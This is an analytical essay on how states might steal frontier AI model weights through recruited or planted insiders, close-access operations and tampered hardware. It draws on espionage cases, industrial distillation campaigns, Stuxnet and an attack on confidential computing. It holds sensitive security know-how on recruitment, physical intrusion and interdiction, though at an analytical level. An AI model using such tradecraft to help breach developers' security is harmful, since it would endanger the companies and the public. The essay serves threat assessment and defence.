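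These biases point in different directions, so there's no simple way to correct for them. The record shows that states have succeeded by both routes, but it can't establish that people were the deciding factor in, say, 80% of the thefts that matter. The strong form of premise 1 requires a share close to that.

### Whether a state has already taken frontier weights

As of early December 2026, no state was publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared it with approved researchers, and in 2024 the French company Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. Both times the source seems to have been someone with authorised access, which mildly supports premise 1, but neither leak involved a state or a closely guarded model.

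The security reviews behind the December estimate of SL3 describe security weaknesses rather than actual thefts. Faisal reports that Anthropic disputed the account of these reviews and told the *Financial Times* that RAND had assessed the company without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had made a similar admission. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own assessment, notes that the company's safeguards were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-days. Anthropic added that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

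A company that can't reliably stop such a thief may not be able to reliably detect one, so the lack of reports is weak evidence. Suppose someone started out thinking there was a 20% chance that a state had already taken some frontier model, and that such a theft would have become public by now 30% of the time. Finding no reports should lower the 20% only to about 15%. (Both starting numbers are invented, but the conclusion would be similar for any low chance of exposure.)

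### Copying a model without taking its weights

Distillation, by contrast, is on the public record. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI described the Chinese campaigns in detail in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024.

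The companies did this by using the models much as customers would, though in breach of the terms of use, so they didn't need the weights, an insider or a break-in. The agencies say the companies sent requests through the developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers, and used grey-market go-betweens to get around bans on access from China. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among engineers. Moonshot, for example, used a large amount of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

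The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but the advisory doesn't establish that it directed them. Some of the advisory's details are also doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic made its own accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek in a threat report of 10 September 2026. This support for the advisory is only partly independent, because the American companies had themselves warned the authorities. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

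The campaigns are a slightly better reason than the silence to doubt that these companies hold stolen weights. If Moonshot had a copy of Fable 5, it could generate all the training data it wanted on its own machines, without go-betweens or the risk that Anthropic would notice. Moonshot kept collecting outputs from outside, which suggests it had no copy. But a spy service with stolen weights might not share them with Moonshot or anyone else, since each company that used them could expose the theft.

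As long as distillation works, a state has less to gain from stealing weights by any route. The agencies advised developers to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share what they learn with each other. If these measures work, distillation will become slower and less effective. Anthropic expects this to make weight theft more attractive by comparison, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company has already delayed training a new model to strengthen its protection against weight theft.

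## Recruited, coerced and planted staff

If premise 1 is right, insiders will be behind many successful thefts of model weights. For each one, a state would need an employee with access to the weights, a way to win that person over, and enough time to get the weights out before anyone stops it.

### How intelligence services recruit

Intelligence officers have written fairly openly about recruitment. Randy Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a cycle that most accounts share. A service spots a possible agent, assesses them, develops a relationship with them, recruits them, and then handles them until the arrangement ends.

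Spotting means looking for people who have, or could get, access to what an intelligence service wants. In a 2025 press release, *Justice Department Charges Two Individuals*, U.S. prosecutors accused Yuance Chen and Liren Lai of carrying out secret tasks in the United States for China's Ministry of State Security. They allege that Chen photographed a board at a Navy recruiting office listing new recruits and their home towns, and sent the pictures to Chinese intelligence.

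Assessing a potential recruit means working out whether they have access to the model weights and what might persuade them to misuse it. Job titles are a poor guide to access, because two engineers with the same title may have different permissions.

Developing a target is usually the slow part. An officer posing as, for example, a businessman or an academic gets to know the target and makes small requests that seem harmless. Yanjun Xu, the Chinese officer whom a US jury convicted in 2021, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk at a Chinese university and paid $3,500 for it. Xu then asked increasingly technical questions and eventually requested a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI, and Belgian police arrested Xu where the two were due to meet next.

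At the recruiting stage, the officer asks the target, more or less explicitly, to work for the service. Handling covers everything after that, including telling the agent what to get, paying them, and keeping them willing and out of trouble.

All this looks much like ordinary professional life until someone asks for something improper. AI engineers often get speaking invitations and job offers from abroad, and nearly all of them are genuine. A company that treated each one as an approach by spies would be overwhelmed by false alarms.

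### Why people agree

Trainers often sum up agents' motives as MICE, for money, ideology, compromise (blackmail and other pressure) and ego. Burkett thought this too crude, since most agents have several motives, and borrowed six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. One is reciprocation, which means that people who have accepted a favour feel they owe one. Another is commitment, which is why a harmless first request matters. Someone who has handed over a public document finds it a little easier to hand over an internal one.

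Money may work less well on people with access to frontier weights than on most known spies, because many of these people are already rich, at least on paper. But a state could outbid their employer, since RAND assumes a budget of millions for even a standard operation. Technicians and contractors are cheaper to bribe, and some have physical access to the machines that store the weights.

High pay also keeps people in their jobs, which suits a service that wants lasting access.

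### Threats, and employees who arrive as spies

Coercion lets an intelligence service skip much of the work of winning over an insider. But a coerced insider has a reason to do as little as possible and to get out if anyone offers a way, whereas someone who spies for money or a cause has a reason to carry on.

How much an employer can help a coerced employee depends on the threat. Soviet intelligence blackmailed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, with photographs of him having sex with men, which was a crime in Britain in the 1950s. He passed on naval secrets for years. This sort of blackmail depends on the secret staying secret, so an employer can weaken it by promising not to punish staff who come forward. But if a foreign government threatens an employee's parents who live in that country, the company can't protect them, and usually the FBI can't either.

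A state can also use an employee's legal status to pressure them. The home government can refuse to renew a passport or stop a visiting employee from leaving, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support its intelligence work. The host country's rules can unintentionally add to the pressure. An engineer on a US work visa who loses a job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave, which is a good reason not to tell the security department about pressure from home if reporting it could put the job at risk.

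Coercion looks uncommon among known American spies. Sixty percent of those in Herbig's database who started in 1990 or later volunteered, so a threat can have started no more than 40% of them. But most US citizens have no close relatives under a hostile government. The figure could be quite different for the international staff of a frontier developer, and nobody has published one. (None of this makes a foreign employee a likely spy. It means that such a person may need more help than a colleague in the same position whose family is safe.)

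To plant someone, an intelligence service recruits them first and then tries to get them hired. Chinese officers paid Glenn Duffie Shriver, an American who had studied in Shanghai, about $70,000 to look for a job in the US government. He failed the State Department's entrance exam twice and applied to the CIA, but the plan collapsed before the agency hired him. A private company should be easier to get into than the CIA, and some have already hired applicants with false identities. Getting onto a team that handles the weights is harder. The plant has to be good enough at machine learning for a frontier developer to hire, and then has to earn access to the weights. Meanwhile, the models the state originally wanted are going out of date.

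### What an insider can hand over

Most employees of a frontier developer know something useful to a spy, and very few of them can deliver the weights.

| What the insider gives | Who could give it | What the state still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The few who can copy the whole file, or attach storage to a machine that holds it in readable form | Find suitable hardware to run the model |
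| Credentials (passwords, login devices, approvals) | Anyone whose account leads towards the weights | Get into the network and copy the file |
| Knowledge of defences | Security staff, many engineers, some technicians and suppliers | Find a way in, and then copy the file |
| Ideas | Most researchers, and anyone who hears them talk | Train a model of its own |

To deliver the weights, an employee needs permission to read them, somewhere to store a terabyte of data, and a way to move it without being detected. If the company's software blocks researchers from accessing the weights file, a researcher could work on a model every day for a year and still have no copy to sell.

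Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and 50 of them can read the full weights. If every employee is equally likely to volunteer to help a state, a volunteer has a 1% chance of being one of the 50. A state that wants the weights probably can't wait for a volunteer with access, so it has to target those 50.

A state that seeks only credentials can target more staff, but it must still hack its way to the weights. A stolen password may also be useless if access requires a physical login device or a second person's approval.

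A state can also learn a lot from an employee who has never seen the weights, including which of the 50 is unhappy.

### Where the plan tends to fail

Asking is dangerous. Suppose that each employee a service approaches has a 5% chance of agreeing and a 10% chance of telling the company, and that the first report ends the operation. With 50 people to ask, the service's chance of getting a recruit before a report is almost exactly 5/(5 + 10), or one in three. Having 500 people to ask would make practically no difference. The service does better only if it raises the ratio of acceptances to reports, which is the purpose of the assessing and developing stages. (AI that picked better targets would raise it too.)

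The recruit then has to get the weights out. Three-quarters of Herbig's spies from 1990 onwards passed on information before anyone stopped them. If a recruit were as likely to succeed with model weights, which seems generous, the whole operation would have a 25% chance of success.

In the two-route model, the threshold for *h*, the chance of success by human and physical means, was 0.875. If each attempt had a 25% chance of success, a state would need eight independent attempts to reach that threshold through insiders alone. By RAND's estimates a top state could make eight attempts, but they wouldn't be independent, because a company that had caught the first two or three would tell its staff, start checking bags and cut the list of 50.

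The 5% and 10% figures are invented, and *h* includes physical routes, so insiders don't have to account for all of it. But a plan works only if every stage does. If it has three stages, each must succeed about 96% of the time for the whole plan to have a 0.875 chance of success, and real recruitments don't look that dependable.

Many insiders are eventually caught, and some go to prison, but by then the secrets they stole may have been abroad for years. The state behind the theft still has what it wanted, so a developer has to catch the insider before the copy leaves.

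### Twitter, where a state did recruit staff

The Twitter case shows that a state can recruit employees of a large American technology company without much difficulty. In *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, the U.S. Department of Justice accused two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, and a Saudi national, Ahmed Almutairi, of acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said Saudi officials had received private information from certain users' accounts.

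Scripps News' *DOJ charges former Twitter employees of spying* describes Almutairi as a go-between for the employees and an official of the Saudi Royal Court. According to the complaint, Abouammo received $100,000 in wire transfers and a watch worth about $20,000, and Alzabarah looked into more than 6,000 accounts, including that of a prominent dissident. An FBI affidavit from the U.S. Department of Justice says Almutairi worked under Saudi "direction and control" for about six months, from November 2014 to May 2015.

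The authorities arrested Abouammo, and Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia. SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia* reports that a jury found Abouammo guilty in 2022 on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Alzabarah has never stood trial, so the figure of 6,000 accounts is still an allegation.

This is good evidence for the recruitment half of premise 1. A state with much less experience than China of spying on technology companies found willing staff, and the known payments to Abouammo were tiny for a government. The other half of the problem, getting the data out, hardly came up, because a dissident's phone number fits on a scrap of paper and Twitter's staff could look up such details one account at a time.

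### Linwei Ding, where the state's role fell away

Ding, the Google engineer prosecutors charged in 2024, took secrets about AI but not a model. He uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. Prosecutors said he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

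A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or something it controls, while theft of trade secrets requires that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner.

Prosecutors had some evidence connecting Ding to the Chinese government. He had applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai authorities and had written that he planned to help China reach an internationally competitive level of computing power. On 20 August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out part of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew of or intended a benefit to the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge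 Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The convictions for stealing trade secrets stood, and Ding is appealing, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes. Each of those counts carries up to ten years in prison.

In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities in the network of MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. China Money Network reported the sanctions and said a jury had convicted Ding of espionage, but left out the acquittal. Someone who reads only about the sanctions could easily conclude, wrongly, that the case is a proven theft for the Chinese state.

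Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That description helped Ding in court, but it also suggests that Google's security was weak, since he kept stealing for about a year with no proven help from a spy service and was arrested almost a year after that. An insider trained and equipped by a state would presumably do better.

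The files were small, however. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes, and a terabyte is more than 160,000 times larger. The case shows that a weak insider plan can work for documents, but a company that misses a few megabytes going to a personal account might still notice a terabyte.

### The recorder at OpenAI

The most recent case began on 30 September 2026, when OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company. He has pleaded not guilty.

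Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026), which draws on the *New York Times* and court papers, reports that Alfozan had worked at Meta and a start-up, became a US permanent resident in 2020, and joined OpenAI in July 2025. The FBI says people used the room to discuss confidential research and strategy. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) adds that executives briefed government officials there.

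**The complaint.** Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the prosecutors' press release, reports that OpenAI believes Alfozan installed the device on about 28 September, and that its contents were encrypted. The room had no camera at the time. The Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the offices showed him near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to enter it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera recorded Alfozan entering on 5 October and checking behind the television. He allegedly left a bag in another room the same day, and OpenAI's security staff found his wallet, identification and a second recorder in it.

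The complaint alleges that Alfozan used a workplace productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's addresses, meeting rooms, room sizes and calendars. Prosecutors also found prompts on his wife's account with an AI chatbot they don't name. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* says the prompts were about building an audio recorder, listening live and encrypting the recordings.

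OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had also used AI, applying its own models to understand the device and where it came from, and so identified the employee who had planted it. The company hasn't explained what the models contributed, and the hallway cameras must have helped. OpenAI fired Alfozan and said that "at this time" it had no indications that he had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

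**The Saudi contacts.** The complaint gave no purpose for the recordings. On 18 October prosecutors filed a memo, mostly about Saudi Arabia, asking the court to keep Alfozan in jail. According to ABC News, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October. The royal wanted him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and wrote in May that "Saudi needs you more" than the United States did. Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he said not before his stock vested.

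Investigators also found a note called "Riyadh tasks", with items such as finding an apartment and a job for his wife. The family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave.

Alfozan's wife and baby son left the country after the arrest. Prosecutors say that the Saudi government had paid for their original tickets and that, after the airline cancelled that flight, a Saudi military official booked them another. His lawyers say that the official is her in-law, and that she left because of a visa problem and planned to return, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which relays the *Wall Street Journal*. To explain the one-way tickets, the lawyers counted 138 airline bookings in his email since January 2021 and found that 96 of them, or 70%, were one-way.

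On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his whole bond, an offer Tse compared to a blank check. Prosecutors told the court that Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both. They also said more charges might follow (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026).

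Five weeks later, prosecutors had filed no such charges. On 24 November, Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, and said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." He pays half the bond and three old friends guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

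Before that hearing, the two sides described the investigation very differently. Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026) quotes CNBC's account of their filings. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", many of which might contain trade secrets. If the device was installed on about 28 September, as OpenAI says, that installation can't explain recordings from earlier in the month. He may have used another recorder or another room, or recorded meetings he attended, but the reports don't establish which.

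### What prosecutors have not alleged

Alfozan faces one charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. As of early December 2026, prosecutors hadn't charged him with espionage, stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. The published filings contain no claim that the royal asked for recordings or that anyone in Saudi Arabia received one. Nobody has accused Alfozan of trying to take model weights.

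The messages would fit the developing stage of a recruitment, but they would fit equally well with a rich country trying to hire an AI engineer, which Saudi Arabia has been doing openly. The job offers alone don't show which it was, and the judge said the government didn't have evidence that would, such as a request for secrets.

Even if everything in the complaint is true, a microphone behind a television collects ideas and perhaps some knowledge of defences, but not weights. The productivity tool may worry a developer more, because an employee with no business in the executive rooms could allegedly use it to study them. If the chatbot did help to build the recorder, AI assisted an insider with something other than hacking, which makes premise 2 a little less safe than it sounds. By OpenAI's account of the search, however, AI also helped to catch the suspect.

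A state may target executives as well as engineers. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, opened an independent investigation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over allegations that he was the target of a Chinese intelligence effort, according to CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang*. The investigation was under way as of 9 November 2026, and the board said it had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised.

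### How far these cases support premise 1

Ding's conviction is enough, even without the OpenAI case, to show that insiders can take secrets from AI companies, and the Twitter verdict shows that a state can recruit in Silicon Valley. But no one has alleged, let alone proved, that a state stole frontier weights in any of these cases. The secrets involved were account records, documents and conversations, which are all far easier to carry than a terabyte of weights.

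The cases give some reason to put *h* well above zero at companies that failed to notice a year of uploads or a month of recordings. But they give little reason to put it near 0.9, because none of the known insiders had to do the hardest part of the job.

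## Physical access and intercepted hardware

Insiders account for only part of *h*, the state's chance of getting the weights by human and physical means. The rest comes from officers who go near the target and from equipment that someone alters before it arrives. Spies sometimes travel only because hacking has failed, and better hacking would then make the trip unnecessary. Premise 2 is therefore open to doubt even here, where it seems safest because software can't do the physical work.

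### A car parked beside the chemical-weapons watchdog

In April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports to target the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. According to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*, they hired a Citroën, scouted the area and parked at the hotel next door with the boot facing the OPCW. The boot contained equipment for intercepting the OPCW's Wi-Fi traffic and login codes.

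Dutch intelligence was watching the whole time. It stopped the operation on 13 April, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. Computer Weekly reported that the Netherlands expelled the four men and made them leave their equipment behind, which gave investigators a detailed look at how the men worked.

American prosecutors later charged these four GRU officers and three others with a hacking campaign that had begun in 2014. No court has tested the charges. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, the GRU sent teams abroad when its hackers in Russia failed to capture passwords, or when the accounts they captured didn't have enough access. The teams worked through Wi-Fi networks, including hotel networks, and passed any access they gained to colleagues in Russia.

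Physical access decided the outcome of these operations only because remote intrusion had fallen short. If the hackers in Russia had been good enough, nobody would have had to work from a car park. Better hacking would therefore have helped a great deal, and AI might make it possible.

The case is also some evidence against the view that top states can already break into any connected network they care about. The GRU sent people to Rio de Janeiro and Lausanne to target sports officials, and prosecutors say it did so because it couldn't get what it wanted remotely.

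The Lausanne trip, in September 2016, was more successful. Prosecutors say two officers broke into the Wi-Fi of a hotel hosting an anti-doping conference and used it to get into the laptop of a senior Canadian official. Other officers then used the stolen credentials to enter the official's network in Canada. AI researchers also go to conferences and stay in hotels, where their employer's guards and cameras can't protect them. A state could probably get a researcher's credentials this way, but it would still have to reach and copy the weights.

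### How Stuxnet got into an isolated plant

Developers that seal their weights off from outside networks can learn from how attackers have reached sealed networks before. The most famous example is Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, and two versions of Stuxnet seem to have reached them in different ways.

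A sample of the early version of Stuxnet surfaced in 2007. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a technical study of the code, Langner (2013) concluded that the attackers had to install this version physically, most likely on a portable computer that engineers used to program the plant's controllers. They could also have passed it on in an infected file on a USB stick.

The design of Stuxnet's early code is good evidence that a person delivered it, but it is much less clear who did so or how. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer working in Dubai, after American and Israeli agencies asked for help. He did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. One of the newspaper's sources said the malware was on a water pump that he installed at Natanz. Van Sabben may not have known what he was doing, and he died in a motorcycle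 accident soon afterwards. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump* reports that Langner said a water pump can't carry a copy of Stuxnet, and that earlier reports had named a USB drive as the method and an Iranian engineer as the recruit.

The version that appeared in 2009 could spread by itself within networks and on USB sticks. It used several zero-days and stolen digital certificates that made it look like legitimate software. Langner thought this suggested the attackers had lost direct access to the computers of authorised staff, or had never had access to the people who installed the system they now wanted to attack.

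The attackers seem to have hacked the plant's suppliers instead. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) reports that a researcher at the security firm Symantec traced every infection to a starting point outside Natanz. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) named five Iranian companies as the first victims, most of them in industrial automation. The worm infected one computer only hours after the attackers finished building it on 22 June 2009, which left almost no time to take a USB stick to Iran. The attackers probably broke into the suppliers' computers remotely and relied on contractors to unknowingly carry the worm into the plant.

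Stuxnet is the best evidence against premise 2 from any sealed network, because better hacking did part of a recruited person's job. AI models are good at finding zero-days, so more states could try the same thing. But the attackers lost their secrecy. The early version looked like an ordinary engineering project, while the later one behaved strangely enough to make any antivirus researcher who saw it look closer. The later version spread to hundreds of thousands of computers, and a small Belarusian firm found it in 2010.

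Stuxnet is a poor guide to theft in one respect, however, because the attackers had to get about half a megabyte into the plant and didn't need to get anything out. A contractor might unknowingly carry a few stolen documents home on an infected laptop, but would probably notice a missing terabyte of disk space.

### What a visitor to a data centre could reach

A data centre has a small permanent staff, but many more people enter it, including guards, cleaners, electricians, cooling engineers and technicians from the companies that made the servers. Many AI sites start running while builders are still working on them. If the AI developer rents its computers, the cloud company decides who comes in, and the developer may not know their names.

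Most of these people never get near a server that holds weights. An escorted visitor sees corridors and a meeting room, and an electrician may work all day in a part of the building with no servers. An intruder has to get through several locked doors and know which rack to look for. RAND's experts thought evading physical access controls was beyond a crime syndicate but well within the reach of a leading state that made it a top priority.

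An intruder who reached the rack could find a full set of model weights in a single server. A server with eight AI chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has about 1.1 terabytes in total, which is enough for a one-terabyte set of weights. But chip memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so unplugging the server to carry it away destroys that copy. The copy on the server's drives survives, but if the company has encrypted it, it can't be read without the key.

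Ordinary encryption doesn't protect weights while they are in use, because a chip has to decrypt them first. *Confidential computing* is meant to close most of this gap. The weights stay encrypted until the machine proves to a separate key server that it is genuine and running approved software, using a digital signature made from a secret inside the processor. The key server then releases the key, and the machine decrypts the weights in a protected area that even its own administrator can't read. If this works, neither a technician who opens the machine nor a hacker who has taken over the administrator's account can read the weights, so confidential computing lowers both *h* and *r*.

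Confidential computing works less well against people who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing under $1,000 between a processor and its memory and recovered the secret that Intel's processors use to prove they are genuine. An attacker with that secret can make an unprotected machine look protected, so a key server might send it decryption keys. The attack also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that their protections were never meant to stop such physical attacks.

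This gives premise 1 some support. As developers adopt confidential computing, it will probably hinder hackers more than intruders, so a larger share of the remaining risk will come from people in the building. But that share can rise even as *h* falls, and the argument works only if *h* is high. It is very hard for a state to get a person to the right rack for long enough to open a server.

### Equipment that arrives already altered

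With interdiction, an attacker doesn't need to break into a building, because the target carries the altered equipment inside. The Soviet Union used this method against the US embassy in Moscow for about eight years.

*Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the NSA, describes the discovery of bugs in 16 IBM electric typewriters from the embassy and the American consulate in Leningrad. Each bug was hidden inside a metal bar that looked solid. It sensed the movement of the parts that positioned the typing ball, identified roughly which character the typist had pressed, and sent the result by radio to a nearby listening post. The first bugged machine had arrived in 1976. Soviet intelligence most likely fitted the bugs while Soviet customs held the typewriters, and the NSA found no sign that any American had helped.

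The bugs were hard to find. They transmitted in very short bursts, on the same frequencies as Soviet television stations, and their operators could switch them off during inspections. An American technician examined typewriters in 1978 but x-rayed only the parts connected to the power supply, which would have missed the bugs of that period because they ran on batteries. The NSA searched thoroughly only after a friendly government found a Soviet bug in its own embassy. The agency then shipped about 11 tons of equipment home and used more than 10,000 sheets of x-ray film.

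Better hacking would not have helped the Soviet Union in 1976, because typewriters were not connected to a network. A spy who wanted the same documents today would probably start with the computers staff use to write them.

Modern agencies with excellent hackers still intercept equipment. The NSA has long run close-access operations, which *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018) compares with the Russian failure in The Hague. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA article leaked by Edward Snowden. It describes how NSA staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to targets abroad, took them to a secret location, installed implants, repacked them and sent them on. A photograph shows people opening a box marked with the name of Cisco, the American network company. The article describes these operations as some of the most productive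 of their kind, because they gave the agency a way into "hard target" networks.

This is probably the best evidence for premise 1 from the history of interdiction. The NSA had some of the world's best hackers and still thought it worth intercepting parcels to plant implants in hardware. But the implants were meant to give remote operators access, so the agency needed good hacking as well.

Israel's attack on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, went one step further up the supply chain. On 17 September 2024, thousands of the group's pagers exploded across Lebanon, and its walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. Israel's prime minister later acknowledged having approved the operation. According to press accounts, Israeli intelligence didn't intercept the pagers in transit. It had them built with explosives inside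 and sold them to Hezbollah through front companies. (Strictly, this makes it tampering at the source, but for premise 2 the difference hardly matters, since somebody still has to build and deliver an altered object.)

Hezbollah switched to pagers largely because it feared that Israel could track and hack its phones. The switch made it more dependent on a delivery that it didn't check, and a developer that isolates its weights could make the same mistake. The *Washington Post* reported that Israel had also listened to Hezbollah through its walkie-talkies for nine years before they exploded. That was a serious loss, but the pagers needed to receive only one message to explode, and neither device had to send out anything close to a terabyte of data.

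The best-known report of altered servers may be wrong. In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to the circuit boards of servers sold by Supermicro, an American company whose boards were made in China. Citing 17 unnamed sources, it said the servers had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer version in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

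The absence of an altered board after eight years counts heavily against the original account, since a single one would have settled the matter. The typewriters and the parcels the NSA intercepted are much better evidence that states can tamper with hardware.

### AI servers on their way to the data centre

Many companies help make and deliver an AI server. Nvidia designs the main chips in the United States, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. Other companies make the circuit boards, power supplies, network cards and cooling parts, and write the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls each component. Workers may assemble the server in Taiwan, Mexico or the United States, and it then travels by air and road to its buyer. Each handover gives someone a chance to alter it, and no single company can check everything.

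The clearest public example of hidden devices in AI servers comes from the US government. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had put location trackers in shipments they thought smugglers might divert to China. The story, carried by Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), cites two people who described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with trackers on the boxes, in the packaging and inside the servers. Dell said it was not aware of any such programme. Fortune (2025) notes that American law enforcement has used such trackers for decades, though their use in chip shipments is fairly new.

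The trackers transmit a server's location but can't access what it computes. Still, their use shows that a government can get inside AI servers on their way to a buyer, apparently without the manufacturer knowing. Such an operation can fail if someone finds the devices, and one source had seen videos of resellers removing trackers.

Criminals can reach the shipments too. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, citing NBC, reports that thieves had stolen more than $100 million of computing and related equipment in transit since June 2026, including $38 million in one incident in Reno. A spy's task would be harder, because a spy would have to return the goods on time with the seals intact. Stealing a new server also wouldn't help a state get the model, because the server contains no weights.

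But the thieves also used hacking, phishing and faked GPS signals, so better hacking can help even with physical theft. Interdiction has several steps, and AI-automated hacking would affect some much more than others.

| Step | How much better hacking would help |
|---|---|
| Learn what the developer has ordered and when it ships | A lot, because suppliers and freight companies keep this on connected computers |
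| Take the crate and return it on time | Little |
| Design an implant for that model of server | Some, because part of the work is finding flaws in firmware |
| Fit the implant without leaving marks | None |
| Have the server end up running the right model | Little |
| Copy the weights and get them out | Some, if they leave through the company's network |

Premise 2 still mostly holds, because the operation is most likely to fail at the steps someone must carry out physically, and hacking barely helps with those.

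A state also has to alter the right server. Suppose that one in five of a developer's new servers will ever hold the weights of its best model. If a state alters one server at random, it has a 20% chance of getting a useful one. If it alters ten, the chance rises to 89%. But if each altered server has a 5% chance of being the one that a technician finds, the state now has a 40% chance of being discovered. (The figures are invented, and servers from one shipment often go to the same part of a data centre, so the ten might all be useful or all be useless.)

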